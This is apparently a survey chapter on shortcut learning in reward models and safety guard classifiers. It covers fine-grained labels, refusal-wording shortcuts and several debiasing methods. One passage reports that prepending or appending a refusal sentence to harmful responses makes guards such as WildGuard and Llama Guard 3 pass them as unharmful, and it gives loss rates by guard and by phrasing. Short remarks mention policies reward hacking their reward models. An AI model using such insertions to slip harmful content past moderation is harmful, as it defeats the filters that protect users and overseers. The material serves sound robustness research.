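Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the critiques with human critiques of the same answers to see whether the reasons matched. One measure is an F1 score for agreement, computed on pairs that all the models judged correctly. The other is the share of correct choices backed by an unreliable critique, meaning one that agrees with at most half of the human's core argument. The table gives the results for the larger model, with parts of the method removed.

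| Version | Mean of seven benchmarks | Agreement with human critiques | Right choice, unreliable critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% | 19.4 | 17.1% |
| No second attempts | 69.3% | 18.2 | 19.9% |
| No grade for critiques | 68.2% | 15.0 | 25.8% |
| Grades and second attempts only where human critiques exist | 67.4% | 17.4 | 22.1% |
| Key-point writer frozen after initial training | 66.7% | 16.4 | 23.0% |

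Grading reduced the share of correct choices that came with unreliable critiques from about one in four to one in six. Agreement with human critiques is still low, although two people judging the same pair might also stress different points. The quality of the critiques is only loosely related to the quality of the choices. The version without grades agreed least with human critiques but chose better than two versions that agreed more. A critique can also match the human one even when the choice depends on something else.

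The evidence on robustness is indirect. On RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, the full method outscored training on choices alone by 1.3 points for the smaller model and 2.1 points for the larger one. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether the gap between Easy and Hard comparisons narrowed.

Li and colleagues also used the larger reward models to train a policy for 100 steps. On AlpacaEval 2, which has a language model compare answers, the policy's length-corrected score rose from 39.6% to 42.8% with the full method and to 40.5% with the reward model trained only on choices. Because of the correction, longer answers are unlikely to explain the difference. On IFEval, which uses simple programs to check whether answers follow instructions, the score rose from 84.8% to 87.1% with the full method (12 more prompts out of 541) and fell to 83.7% with the other reward model (6 fewer).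 The IFEval result is the better sign of robustness, because a policy that was exploiting its reward model could easily score well when another language model is the judge and still fail these mechanical checks. However, 100 steps is a short time for reward hacking to develop.

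## Harm classifiers trained on violation categories

Content policies often list violation categories, but many guard models learn only to predict whether content violates the policy. Some of the models that do name a category output it only after the verdict.

### What current guards predict

The simplest guards make a single decision, such as whether a response is harmful. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard, makes three: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response refuses the request. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) justifies the third with the example of a user asking how to kill a Python process (a running program). A reply is harmless whether it helps or refuses, so harm labels alone can't show that a model refuses too much. The paper lists as a limitation that WildGuard doesn't predict categories of harm, although its training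 data cover 13 of them.

Meta's Llama Guard 3 has violation categories, including one for hate, but its first output token is "safe" or "unsafe", so the verdict comes before any category. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) trained a guard at NVIDIA that also predicts both a verdict and categories. They point out that a deployed system usually has to tell users why it blocked a request.

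Other guards use more than two safety levels. Qwen3Guard adds "controversial" between "safe" and "unsafe". SafeAtlas Guard, from *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), writes one of five safety levels and then a category. GuardReasoner instead writes out its reasoning before it decides.

When the category follows the verdict, learning it is an auxiliary task, just like learning to write a reason after the verdict.

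### Topics and acts

Some policy categories name a topic, such as weapons or drugs, and others name an act, such as threatening someone. The difference affects which features training on the labels reinforces.

Suppose a quarter of the unsafe prompts in a dataset belong to a "weapons" category, and the word "gun" appears in 80% of those and 2% of the rest. If an unsafe prompt contains the word, the chance that its category is "weapons" is

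(0.25 × 0.80) / (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.02) = 0.93.

A network can identify this category mostly from the word "gun". If the safe training prompts include few questions about hunting or gun storage, the verdict can depend on the same word, and the guard will reject such questions.

Now suppose the categories are threats, requests for instructions, and praise of violence, and "gun" is equally common in all three. The word no longer helps predict the category. The network has to represent what the writer is doing, which also distinguishes a threat from a question about safe gun storage.

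Categories based on acts can also encourage shortcuts, because acts have typical wording. A category for requests for dangerous instructions could teach a classifier to rely on command verbs such as "write" and "create", which already correlate with the harmful label in WildGuard's data. Intent is harder to label than topic or act. In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) decided against sorting sexist posts by motive because a writer's intent is hard to judge without context.

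Real lists mix categories defined largely by the words themselves with categories that aren't. For example, Ghosh and colleagues' Aegis 2.0 dataset includes profanity alongside illegal weapons and threats.

The 15 categories in SafeAtlas-VL are linked more directly to keywords, because Wang and colleagues selected images for each category by matching them to keyword phrases and scene descriptions. Their largest guard named the right category for 88% of cases of risky financial practices but only 53% of cases of false beliefs, where it helps to know what is true. It also reached 85% on defamation, which is an act rather than a topic, so topics aren't always easier. A direct test would be to train one guard on topics and another on acts, then count how often each rejects harmless questions that contain alarming topic words.

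### Joint training in WildGuard

Rao and colleagues trained a separate model for each of WildGuard's three decisions to test whether learning one improves performance on the others. The table compares F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. "Adversarial" refers to jailbreak-style prompts and the responses to them.

| Decision and test | Trained jointly | Trained separately |
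|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm, public benchmarks | 86.1% | 86.0% |
| Prompt harm, WildGuard's test set | 88.9% | 89.2% |
| Prompt harm, adversarial part | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Response harm, public benchmarks | 82.4% | 76.4% |
| Response harm, WildGuard's test set | 75.4% | 74.8% |
| Response harm, adversarial part | 68.4% | 67.2% |
| Refusal, XSTest | 92.8% | 93.3% |
| Refusal, WildGuard's test set | 88.6% | 87.3% |
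| Refusal, adversarial part | 88.5% | 87.0% |

The joint model did better on seven of the nine tests, but six of those gains are between 0.1 and 1.5 points. The seventh, for response harm on public benchmarks, is 6.0 points and may be due to additional training text. Of WildGuard's 86,759 training examples, 48,783 are prompts without a response, which the joint model trains on but a model that judges only responses can't use.

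Another ablation supports this explanation. Rao and colleagues removed 9,491 human-written prompts that came from older datasets and had no responses. The joint model's score for response harm on the public benchmarks fell to 76.4%, the same as the separate model's. So the joint model may have gained from seeing more texts rather than from having three labels for the same text.

WildGuard's refusal label also marks a possible cue rather than a category of harm, much like the identity labels in toxicity classifiers. WildGuard relied heavily on refusal wording.

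### Refusal wording as a shortcut

WildGuard's training data include 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* found that all 10,651 refusals among them were labelled unharmful, while 78% of the other responses were labelled harmful. A classifier could therefore match 89% of these labels by calling every refusal unharmful and everything else harmful. GuardReasoner's training data have almost the same pattern, and only 114 of its 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful.

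The pattern follows from how Rao and colleagues produced the responses. They sent each prompt to several language models with an instruction either to refuse or to comply, then used GPT-4 to check the results. Their definition of compliance includes responses that refuse at first and then comply. The audit counted labels, not phrases, so some of the harmful responses may contain refusal wording, though evidently too few to prevent the shortcut.

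To test for it, the researchers inserted a short refusal into responses that people had labelled harmful. They tried three refusals and three control sentences: one offering the requested information, one mentioning safety and one stating an unrelated fact. The table shows the results for 282 harmful responses from WildGuard's test set, with the sentence placed at the start. A response counts as lost if the guard originally classified it as harmful and at least one of the three sentences changed the verdict to "unharmful".

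| Guard | Training data | Caught originally | Lost with a refusal | Lost with a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuard's | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GuardReasoner's | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GuardReasoner's | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
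| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron reasoning guard 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages are shares of all harmful responses, including those a guard missed from the beginning. WildGuard later missed more than half of the responses it had initially caught.

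Having categories did not protect Llama Guard 3. At the start of a response, its larger version was only slightly more sensitive to refusals than to control sentences. But on the Aegis 2.0 test set, a refusal at the end of the response made the larger version lose 23.9% of harmful responses and the smaller one 39.1%. The smaller version had caught only 48.7% of them originally, so it lost four-fifths of what it had found. (The published controls cover only the start of the response, so part of this effect may come from adding any sentence at all.)

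Reasoning before the verdict didn't prevent the mistake in GuardReasoner either. With six refusal phrases to choose from instead of three, the losses rose to 28.1% for the smaller version and 18.4% for the larger.

The effect on WildGuard grew as the inserted text became a more complete refusal. A fragment that only mentioned the request had no effect. A bare statement of inability made WildGuard stop flagging 4.6% of harmful responses, a full sentence of refusal 21.4%, and the same sentence with an apology 37.7%. This suggests that WildGuard responds to the meaning of a refusal, not just to individual words, so removing a few words from the training data might not remove the effect.

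When WildGuard's harm verdict flipped, its refusal label also changed in only 61.6% of cases. Across the five guards that label refusals, this share ranged from 18.6% for the larger Qwen3Guard to 65.5% for the smaller GuardReasoner. If the guards had simply mistaken these responses for refusals, the label should have changed every time the verdict did, although in some cases the guard may have labelled the response a refusal from the start. The figures still suggest that refusal wording can change a guard's harm verdict even when the guard correctly labels the response as compliance.

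### Removing the parts that carry the shortcut

The researchers then tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the guards. They gave every attention head and neuron in a guard an on-off switch and trained only the switches. The components left on had to reproduce the guard's ordinary outputs, and those turned off had to reproduce its mistakes on responses with added refusals. For most guards, they trained the switches on 300 such mistakes and 150 ordinary examples. They then permanently disabled the components that were off, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total.

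This masking lowered the average loss from 16.4% to 3.4% across seven guards, excluding the two trained on Aegis data. WildGuard's loss fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. Losses also fell when the refusal came in the middle or at the end, although the switches had been trained only on refusals at the start. The average F1 score for harm changed by 0.3 points, and F1 for recognising genuine refusals changed by at most 2.1 points for any guard.

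Part of the improvement may come from the guards labeling more responses harmful overall. After masking, they caught 76.7% of unmodified harmful responses on average, up from 71.6%. Since F1 did not rise, they must also have raised more false alarms. For the smaller Llama Guard 3, the published scores imply that the share of flagged responses that were harmful fell from about 70% to 56%.

A cruder version disabled only neurons in WildGuard. Refusals at the start of responses then changed no verdicts, but the guard detected just 30% of harmful responses, which left few correct detections for a refusal to reverse.

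The full version worked far better and needed no fine-grained labels. This suggests that WildGuard had already learned enough about harmful content to judge most of these responses correctly, but that refusal wording overrode what it had learned. For this shortcut at least, the main problem was probably not a lack of content features.

### Aegis 2.0 and the confounds

On refusals, WildGuard, which names no categories, did worst, while the two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data, which include categories, did best. This is consistent with a benefit from fine-grained labels, but the guards also differ in their starting models, sizes, training texts and methods. In each of the three families tested at two sizes, the smaller guard lost 6 to 7 points more on average.

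*When Refusal Looks Safe* instead credits the way NVIDIA built Aegis 2.0. Ghosh and colleagues took prompts from existing collections, including jailbreaks, and had an older model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, answer them. At least three people judged each conversation as a whole. They could choose from 12 core categories or describe a hazard the list lacked, and the team later sorted those descriptions into nine narrower categories. Because the response in a conversation judged unsafe might have been a refusal, three language models then voted on whether the response itself was harmful.

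Mistral complied with many harmful requests, so the dataset had few refusals. The team therefore had Gemma-2-27B write 5,200 safe responses. Some refuse outright, and others offer different help, explain possible consequences or steer the conversation to a safer subject.

These responses give a guard examples of safe answers without standard refusal wording, so that wording alone identifies a smaller share of the safe answers. But a refusal in Aegis 2.0 still counts as safe, and the new responses don't include refusals followed by harmful content, which would directly contradict the shortcut.

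Ghosh and colleagues trained a guard with and without the 5,200 responses. The average F1 score over four tests was 0.808 with the responses and 0.803 without, but they did not compare the two versions' sensitivity to added refusals. Inserting refusals into the test responses for both versions would show whether the additional data explain the low losses.

The same experiments provide some evidence about categories. The team took the version without the 5,200 responses and dropped the nine narrower categories, keeping the core ones. Average F1 fell from 0.803 to 0.787. F1 fell from 0.847 to 0.789 on responses to XSTest prompts but rose from 0.759 to 0.789 on OpenAI's moderation data.

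The narrower categories improved the verdicts on average, but not necessarily by changing what the guard learned from each example. The category list is also part of the instructions given to the guard with every case. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the gain to hazards such as phishing and malware, which occur in the test data but not among the core categories. The guard may have improved only because the longer list spelled out more of what the policy forbids. Both versions used categories, so the experiment doesn't compare training with categories to training on verdicts alone.

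A policy can also change after training. Ghosh and colleagues added four new categories to the guard's instructions: financial advice, legal advice, medical advice and requests for explicit images. The guard's F1 scores on these categories ranged from 0.699 to 0.895. Training on additional conversations about whether a chatbot should stay on its assigned topic raised all four scores, by 1.5 to 7.3 points. That gain, too, came from new examples, not from finer labels on the old ones.

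### Severity levels in SafeAtlas-VL

Wang and colleagues report a much larger gain from finer labels, about ten points of F1, but their labels are for the level of risk, not its type. Their dataset has 1.5 million image-based examples, including users' requests about the images and models' responses.

Three existing guard models classified each request and response. Qwen3Guard gave one of three verdicts, and GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 each gave one of two, so there were 12 possible combinations. The researchers grouped these into five levels, using the share of cases with each combination that were labelled unsafe in two existing datasets. For requests, this share was 2.7% at the lowest level, 55.8% at the middle level and 96.5% at the highest. The levels therefore measure how likely a case is to be unsafe, based on the guards' agreement, and only indirectly how serious it is.

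Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes on either two labels or five. The models' average F1 over 11 tests ranged from 67.8% to 68.3% with two labels and from 77.9% to 78.7% with five.

However, the two versions were trained on different examples. The binary version used only the lowest and highest levels, so the five-level version had more data, including disputed cases, where a simple cue may often give the wrong answer. A fairer comparison would have kept every example and merged the five levels into "safe" and "unsafe".

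Labels made from guards' verdicts can also pass on the guards' shortcuts. If refusal wording leads all three guards to accept a harmful response, that response is labeled with the safest level in the training data. The SafeAtlas models also learn the 15 harm categories, but the ablation doesn't include a version without them, so it doesn't show what the categories contributed.

### Three levels of labels for sexism

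Research on hateful and sexist posts comes closer to testing the effect of type labels. Kirk and colleagues organised a competition on EDOS, a dataset of 20,000 posts from Reddit and Gab. Every post has a label for whether it is sexist, and the sexist posts also have one of four categories (threats, derogation, animosity and prejudiced discussion) and one of 11 narrower types, such as backhanded compliments. These categories mostly describe what a post does rather than its topic.

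The best macro F1 scores, which give each class equal weight, were 0.875 for the binary task, 0.733 for the four categories and 0.561 for the 11 types. Several of the best systems were trained on more than one task at once, but they also used other improvements, such as further pretraining on unlabelled posts. In the binary task, a team that only fine-tuned a group of models on the labelled data scored within 0.001 of the winner.

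Goldzycher (2023), in *CL-UZH at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, separated the effect of joint training more carefully. The system reads a post together with a label description and decides whether the label applies. The tasks therefore share every weight, including the output layer used for both "sexism" and "threats". Each result is an average of three runs.

| Training | Sexist or not | Four categories | 11 types |
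|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 0.840 | 0.202 | 0.122 |
| One task, with label descriptions | 0.851 | 0.160 | 0.098 |
| All three tasks, with label descriptions | 0.851 | 0.504 | 0.248 |

Joint training made the model much better at identifying types of sexism but left the binary score unchanged. The small gain in the binary task came entirely from the label descriptions. This negative result is useful because the finer labels described the same posts and the network could share features between tasks. One likely reason is that only 24% of the training posts are sexist and have a type label, while the rest form a single class.

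An older experiment found small gains from other auxiliary tasks. In *AngryBERT*, Awal, Cao and colleagues (2021) trained a hate speech classifier to also recognise emotions and the targets of abuse, using separate datasets for those tasks. Its F1 was 0.4, 1.3 and 1.3 points higher on three datasets than that of BERT trained on hate speech alone. The classifier also had extra layers for each task, which probably account for part of the improvement, because a simpler joint model trained on the same tasks gained less than 0.3 points on two of the datasets and 0.9 on the third.

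Errors in the EDOS competition suggest that shortcuts remained. The ten best binary systems all misclassified the same 162 of 4,000 test posts. Kirk and colleagues inspected 100 of these and judged that the systems were wrong in 76 cases and the labels in 24. The false alarms included objections to sexism and neutral descriptions of groups associated with it. The sexist posts that the systems missed included jokes, insincere compliments and uncommon insults. One would expect these errors from classifiers that rely on hostile tone and familiar vocabulary, although inspecting the errors can't establish their cause.

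### Bias towards identity terms

The comparisons by Goldzycher and by Awal and colleagues use F1 scores, which don't show whether joint training made the classifiers less likely to react to the mere mention of a group. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) measured that reaction, but in existing classifiers, in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*. They filled each of 333 sentence templates from the HateCheck test set with the names of seven groups in turn. Then they compared each sentence's hatefulness score with the median for its template, so that only the group's name could explain the difference.

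All the classifiers gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, black people and Muslims, and lower scores to those about women and disabled people. The largest bias was in a classifier whose developers had tried to reduce bias. It scored sentences about black people 0.34 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama Guard 3 was biased in the same directions, even though Jin and colleagues used its hate category rather than its general verdict. The larger version was less biased than the smaller one.

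Perspective's score for "identity attack", a narrower label than toxicity, was also uneven across groups. On more realistic examples written by a language model, it detected 97% of the hateful texts about black people but only 55% of those about disabled people. These texts differ in more than the group they mention, so identity bias may not explain the whole gap.

Jin and colleagues did not compare classifiers trained with and without type labels, so their results show only that narrower categories can coexist with identity bias. Vaidya and colleagues came closer to a direct test and found no benefit from predicting toxicity subtypes.

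### Naming kinds of harmless content

Jin and colleagues also found that classifiers often mistake anger or sadness about hate for hate itself. Someone who objects to a sexist remark may repeat its words, and someone who describes being mistreated has to mention what happened. A single "not sexist" class doesn't distinguish these posts from posts about football.

In *Beyond Binary Classification*, De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026) subdivide both sexist and harmless content in FineMuSe, a dataset of 828 Spanish-language videos. They use four labels for sexist content and three for harmless content. The harmless labels cover counter-speech (which rejects sexist behaviour), reports of sexist experiences, and all other harmless content.

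If a text classifier learns these types as output classes, the type term of its loss rewards learning features that distinguish counter-speech. But the easiest such feature to learn may be sexist vocabulary, which is also what leads the classifier to reject counter-speech as sexist. If 10% of harmless texts are counter-speech, and sexist vocabulary appears in 90% of those and 5% of the other harmless texts, then a harmless text with such vocabulary is counter-speech two-thirds of the time. The classifier could therefore lower the type term a good deal by detecting that vocabulary.

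Labels that apply to both harmful and harmless content avoid this problem. FineMuSe also labels irony and humour in both sexist and harmless videos. A cue that only separates sexist from harmless content can't predict irony if irony is equally common in both. But only ten sexist videos and 23 harmless ones are labelled ironic, which is too few to train on.

De Grazia and colleagues tested existing language models without further training, and their tests of the finer labels covered only the four types of sexism, not the harmless types. The argument for labeling types of harmless content therefore still needs to be tested by training a classifier on those labels and measuring its false alarms.

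WildGuard's data would make such an experiment fairly easy. Rao and colleagues generated harmless prompts that look dangerous from ten named kinds of misleading case, including words with two meanings, figurative language, definitions and historical events, but they did not train WildGuard to predict these kinds. Their guidelines also cover responses that refuse and then comply, which WildGuard fails to catch when the content is harmful. Labelling those responses as a separate type would help only if the training set contained enough of them, and adding them with an ordinary "harmful" label might work just as well.

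## What fine-grained labels cost, and what else removes shortcuts

Annotators find it harder to name a flaw than to give an overall verdict, and labeling by flaw divides the same data into smaller groups. Both problems are worst for rare flaws. Developers could instead spend the effort on other ways of reducing shortcuts, some of which need no extra annotation.

### Agreement falls as labels get finer

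Before labelling the sexist posts in EDOS, Kirk and colleagues tested annotators on 200 posts with known answers. The majority vote of 19 trained annotators correctly classified 96% of the posts as sexist or not. It also matched the right category, out of four, for 84% of the 57 sexist posts, and the right type, out of 11, for 72%. The majority vote of untrained crowdworkers classified nearly every post as sexist, and matched the right category for only 28% of the sexist posts and the right type for only 14%.

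These figures measure agreement with a reference answer, not agreement among annotators. The 72% comes from only 57 posts, so its standard error is about 6 points. In the full dataset, three annotators labelled each post, and the finer labels got less checking. An expert reviewed every verdict that was not unanimous, but reviewed a category or type only if no two annotators agreed.

Ghosh and colleagues report one overall agreement figure for Aegis 2.0, about 74%, which doesn't separate verdicts from categories. Even the verdicts were often unclear, with the majority choosing "needs caution" in 13% of the conversations that people labelled. The team treated these as safe in training. Categories also overlap, so one user's question about shipping a bomb to a friend counts as both illegal weapons and criminal planning. When three language models labelled the responses, the team used the majority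 verdict but kept every category that any model assigned.

Overlap is a particular problem when the types are output classes, because their probabilities must add up to 1. If annotators split evenly between two categories that both fit, a network minimizes its loss by giving each a probability of 0.5, which still leaves a loss of 0.69 that better features can't remove. Separate yes-or-no outputs avoid this if annotators mark every category that applies.

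Accuracy is also harder to measure on rare types. The rarest type in EDOS, condescending explanations, has 47 training posts and 14 test posts, so a single test post changes the measured accuracy on that type by 7 points. The best systems often confused insulting descriptions of women with gender stereotypes. Kirk and colleagues could not tell whether such confusion arose because the types are similar or because some have more posts than others.

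### A budget of 10,000 labels

Suppose, using invented numbers, that annotators sort 10,000 unsafe texts into 14 violation categories. The largest category has 2,400 texts, the seventh largest has 500 and the rarest has 40. The annotators correctly mark every text as unsafe but give 15% of them the wrong category, and these errors are spread evenly across the other 13 categories.

| Category | Texts that belong to it | Correctly labelled | Wrongly given this label | Share of its labels that are right |
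|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,400 | 2,040 | 88 | 96% |
| Seventh largest | 500 | 425 | 110 | 79% |
| Rarest | 40 | 34 | 115 | 23% |

The rarest category has 34 correctly labeled examples, but annotators mistakenly assign it more than three times as many texts. If they instead chose wrong categories in proportion to category size, they would mistakenly assign it only about 7 texts, and 83% of its labels would be right. Real mistakes probably cluster on similar categories, so a rare category that resembles a common one is most at risk of wrong labels.

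Holding out a fifth of the data for testing leaves about 27 of the correct examples for training. If a keyword such as "gun" appears in 80% of them, only about five examples without the keyword remain that could teach a classifier not to depend on it.

Collecting 500 correct examples of the rarest category by random sampling would mean labelling about 147,000 unsafe texts. Searching for likely examples takes much less labelling, but searching by keyword makes those keywords a shortcut in the data. Kirk and colleagues combined six sampling methods for EDOS, partly to vary the vocabulary and topics.

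### Weighting rare categories in Baszta

Developers often give rare categories more weight in the loss. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested this on a small Polish safety classifier with separate yes-or-no outputs for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They trained it with and without category weights on about 26,000 texts. Each category's weight was 1 minus its share of the training texts, which gave 0.82 for sexual content and 0.94 for self-harm.

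The table shows F1 scores. The scores in the first two rows are averages over all five categories. Gadzi Język is a set of adversarial prompts kept out of training.

| Test | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data | 0.911 | 0.914 |
| Gadzi Język | 0.699 | 0.656 |
| KLEJ CBD | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| HateCheck-PL | 0.644 | 0.613 |
| BAN-PL | 0.667 | 0.663 |
| PolyGuard-PL | 0.562 | 0.511 |

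Weighting slightly improved the validation score but lowered the scores on most of the new data. Self-harm had the largest weight, yet its F1 on Gadzi Język rose only from 0.820 to 0.824. Hate had the second-largest weight, and its F1 fell from 0.575 to 0.439.

The Gadzi Język result is shaky. Of the set's 520 prompts, 97% concern crime and only four are vulgar. The researchers had also used the set to choose the unweighted model. Weighting clearly helped on only one of the other four benchmarks, which they had not used to choose that model.

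Górski and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on counts of words and short letter sequences. It scored 0.868 on the validation data, not far below the neural network's 0.911. On Gadzi Język, with both models' thresholds set on other data, the simple classifier scored 0.462 and the network scored 0.496. Vocabulary alone was therefore enough for most of this task, even though the labels named five kinds of harm.

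### Falling back on a broader label

A hierarchy of labels can limit the damage from wrong types. In the EDOS test, annotators named the right type for 72% of sexist posts and the right category for 84%, so about 12 of every 28 wrong types still belonged to the right category. Where annotators disagree about the type, a developer can train on the category instead, using the loss

−log Σ p(type), summed over the types in the category.

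Suppose a post is a backhanded compliment, and the model gives that type a probability of 0.5 and gives 0.3 to gender stereotypes, which belong to the same category. If the annotators wrongly labelled the post a stereotype, training on the type gives a loss of 1.20 and pushes the model away from the right answer. Training on the category gives a loss of 0.22 and doesn't favour either type over the other in this way. Rare types also benefit from training on the category, because it has more examples. Condescending explanations have 47 training posts, but their category has 1,165.

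Only the annotation figures support this, because Kirk and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without such a fallback. Chen and colleagues found that randomising 10% of subclass labels turned a gain into a loss, but they used only two levels and so had no middle level to fall back on. Falling back also loses some of the detail that made the finer labels attractive.

### Buying examples instead of categories

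The Aegis 2.0 experiments allow a rough comparison between finer categories and new examples. The nine narrower categories raised a guard's average F1 from 0.787 to 0.803. Adding the 5,200 safe responses instead raised it to 0.813. With both, it was 0.808, so the narrower categories didn't help once the guard had the new responses. These differences are small, and F1 doesn't measure shortcut use, but the new responses needed no human annotation.

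New examples made a larger difference in Baszta. Most of its training texts were statements, while the prompts in the Gadzi Język benchmark are commands. Górski and colleagues had a language model write 340 crime-related commands, and they estimate that this kind of data improved results on the crime category by about 40 points. They matched the commands to the benchmark's style, so part of the gain comes from preparing for the test.

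The classifier may also have learned a new shortcut. If nearly all the commands in the training data are harmful, a classifier can learn to treat commands as a sign of harm, and Gadzi Język has too few safe prompts to reveal this. With thresholds tuned on that benchmark, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime. The thresholds alone may explain that failure, but adding harmless commands is part of fixing either problem.

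### Giving less weight to pairs that depend on style

In *DynaCF*, Liu and colleagues reduce shortcuts in a reward model by changing how much each training pair counts. Before training, they use simple rules to make edited copies of each preferred answer, with plainer formatting, fewer stock phrases or a more neutral tone. They discard copies that differ too much from the original, and edits to mathematics and code must leave the numbers unchanged.

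During training, the current reward model compares the original and each edited copy with the same rejected answer. If m is the original score gap and m_k is the gap with edited copy k, the pair's sensitivity is

s = average of |m − m_k| + μ × (share of copies for which m_k < 0),

where μ sets the penalty for a reversed preference. The pair's weight in the loss is then

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

For example, if removing the headings from a preferred answer reduces its lead from 3.0 points to 2.4, the pair gets a weight of 0.4. If the lead falls only to 2.9, the weight is 0.9. Editing should have little effect on pairs whose preferred answer is plain, so they should keep most of their weight. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs in which style can't explain the preference.

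The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench for reward models of two sizes.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| 4 billion parameters, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| 8 billion parameters, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| 8 billion parameters, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy narrowed by 8.9 points for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger one, and Normal accuracy rose. We would expect this if the models relied less on style overall, rather than just switching to the opposite style preference. Both versions learned from the same preference data, so the comparison is better controlled than most.

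The sensitivity scores have to be updated during training. When the researchers calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model's Hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. Scores from a model that hasn't yet learned to judge answers can't identify which pairs will later encourage a shortcut. Frequent updates require extra computation because the model also has to score the edited copies.

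DynaCF doesn't need anyone to label which pairs contain a shortcut, but its editing rules cover only the cues that their designers thought of. The rules also apply only to the preferred answers, so a cue that makes rejected answers look bad can go undetected.

### Penalising cues in the loss

Ye and colleagues put the cues directly into the training objective. Their method, PRISM, starts with a list of cues and a measurement of each one in every answer. They counted length and variety of vocabulary automatically and had GPT-4o rate qualities such as sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 10. The loss for a pair is

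−log σ(score gap − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ_j (correlation between score and cue j)²,

with the correlations calculated over a batch of answers. K measures how similar the two answers are in the listed cues. It is close to 1 for similar answers and close to 0 for very different ones, so the model needs a larger score gap to reach the same loss when the cues can't separate the pair. The last term penalises scores that rise or fall with a cue.

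The K term has only a small effect. Ye and colleagues kept λ₁ at or below 0.1, which raises the gradient weight of a pair with equal scores from 0.500 to at most 0.525. The correlation penalty probably accounts for most of the method's effect.

On RM-Bench, PRISM's scores barely correlated with length, tone or sycophancy, while those of an ordinary reward model built on the same language model correlated strongly with length. But PRISM scored 90.6% on Easy comparisons and only 46.9% on Hard ones. A Skywork reward model built on the same language model, but trained on different data, scored 89.0% and 46.6%. Markdown formatting may explain some of the gap between Easy and Hard, since it varies between them and was not on PRISM's list of shortcuts.

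A list of features to penalise can also include too much. GPT-4o's helpfulness ratings were among the penalised features, and helpfulness is close to what a reward model is supposed to measure. Removing every correlation with those ratings could make the reward model's scores worse.

### Separating cues without a list

CausalRM, from Yang and colleagues, doesn't require a list of cues. It splits the network's internal representation of an answer into two vectors and calculates the score from only the first. An extra output layer is trained to predict people's preferences from the second vector, while a reversed gradient trains the network to make that prediction fail. A decoder is trained to rebuild the original representation from both vectors, which prevents the network from discarding information. A penalty also limits how much information each vector holds.

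The researchers want cues such as length to end up in the second vector, where they can't affect the score, but it isn't obvious that the loss achieves this. Length helps predict preferences in the training data, so the reversed gradient should push it out of the second vector, and the decoder then makes the network more likely to keep it in the first. Only the limit on the first vector's information counteracts this.

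To test the method on dialogue, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was therefore the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of answers, regardless of preference. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the change from a model trained without the phrase.

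| Reward model | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% (−11.4) | 53.9% (−5.8) |
| InfoRM | 66.8% (−4.0) | 57.3% (−2.5) |
| CausalRM | 70.6% (−1.7) | 61.2% (−1.1) |

CausalRM was the most robust. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information but doesn't split it into two vectors, achieved much of the same improvement. This suggests the limit matters more than the split, though the methods differ in other details.

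The researchers also used these methods to train policies on mathematics problems with checkable final answers. On problems like those in training, the policy trained with CausalRM solved 74.0%, compared with 67.8% for the standard reward model. The policy trained with InfoRM solved only 48.0%, down from 66.9% before reinforcement learning, so resistance to one planted phrase is weak evidence about what else a policy might exploit.

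### Switching off cue features after training

Sun and colleagues leave the reward model's weights unchanged. Their SteerRM method first has a language model write 500 answers in Markdown, then makes a plain-text copy of each with the same wording. Among the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the reward model's activations, the researchers look for those that respond strongly and consistently to Markdown. For each feature, they compute

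feature score = average difference between the versions ÷ (variation in that difference + ε),

after rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The researchers then set the ten highest-scoring features to zero whenever the reward model scores an answer, and rebuild the activations from what remains.

SteerRM raised Hard accuracy and lowered Easy accuracy. Normal accuracy, which should not depend on format, fell by only about 1 point on average. SteerRM also switched off features related to the polite phrases that had misled one reward model, which brought that model's accuracy back from 61.0% to 66.0%.

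Developers still have to choose the features for each model. When Sun and colleagues took features identified in a Skywork model and suppressed them in a model called Tulu, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. Tulu had apparently used some of the same features to judge content. The method also needs a sparse autoencoder that fits the model. Like masking components in safety classifiers, it can help only if the model has learned something better to use in place of the cue.

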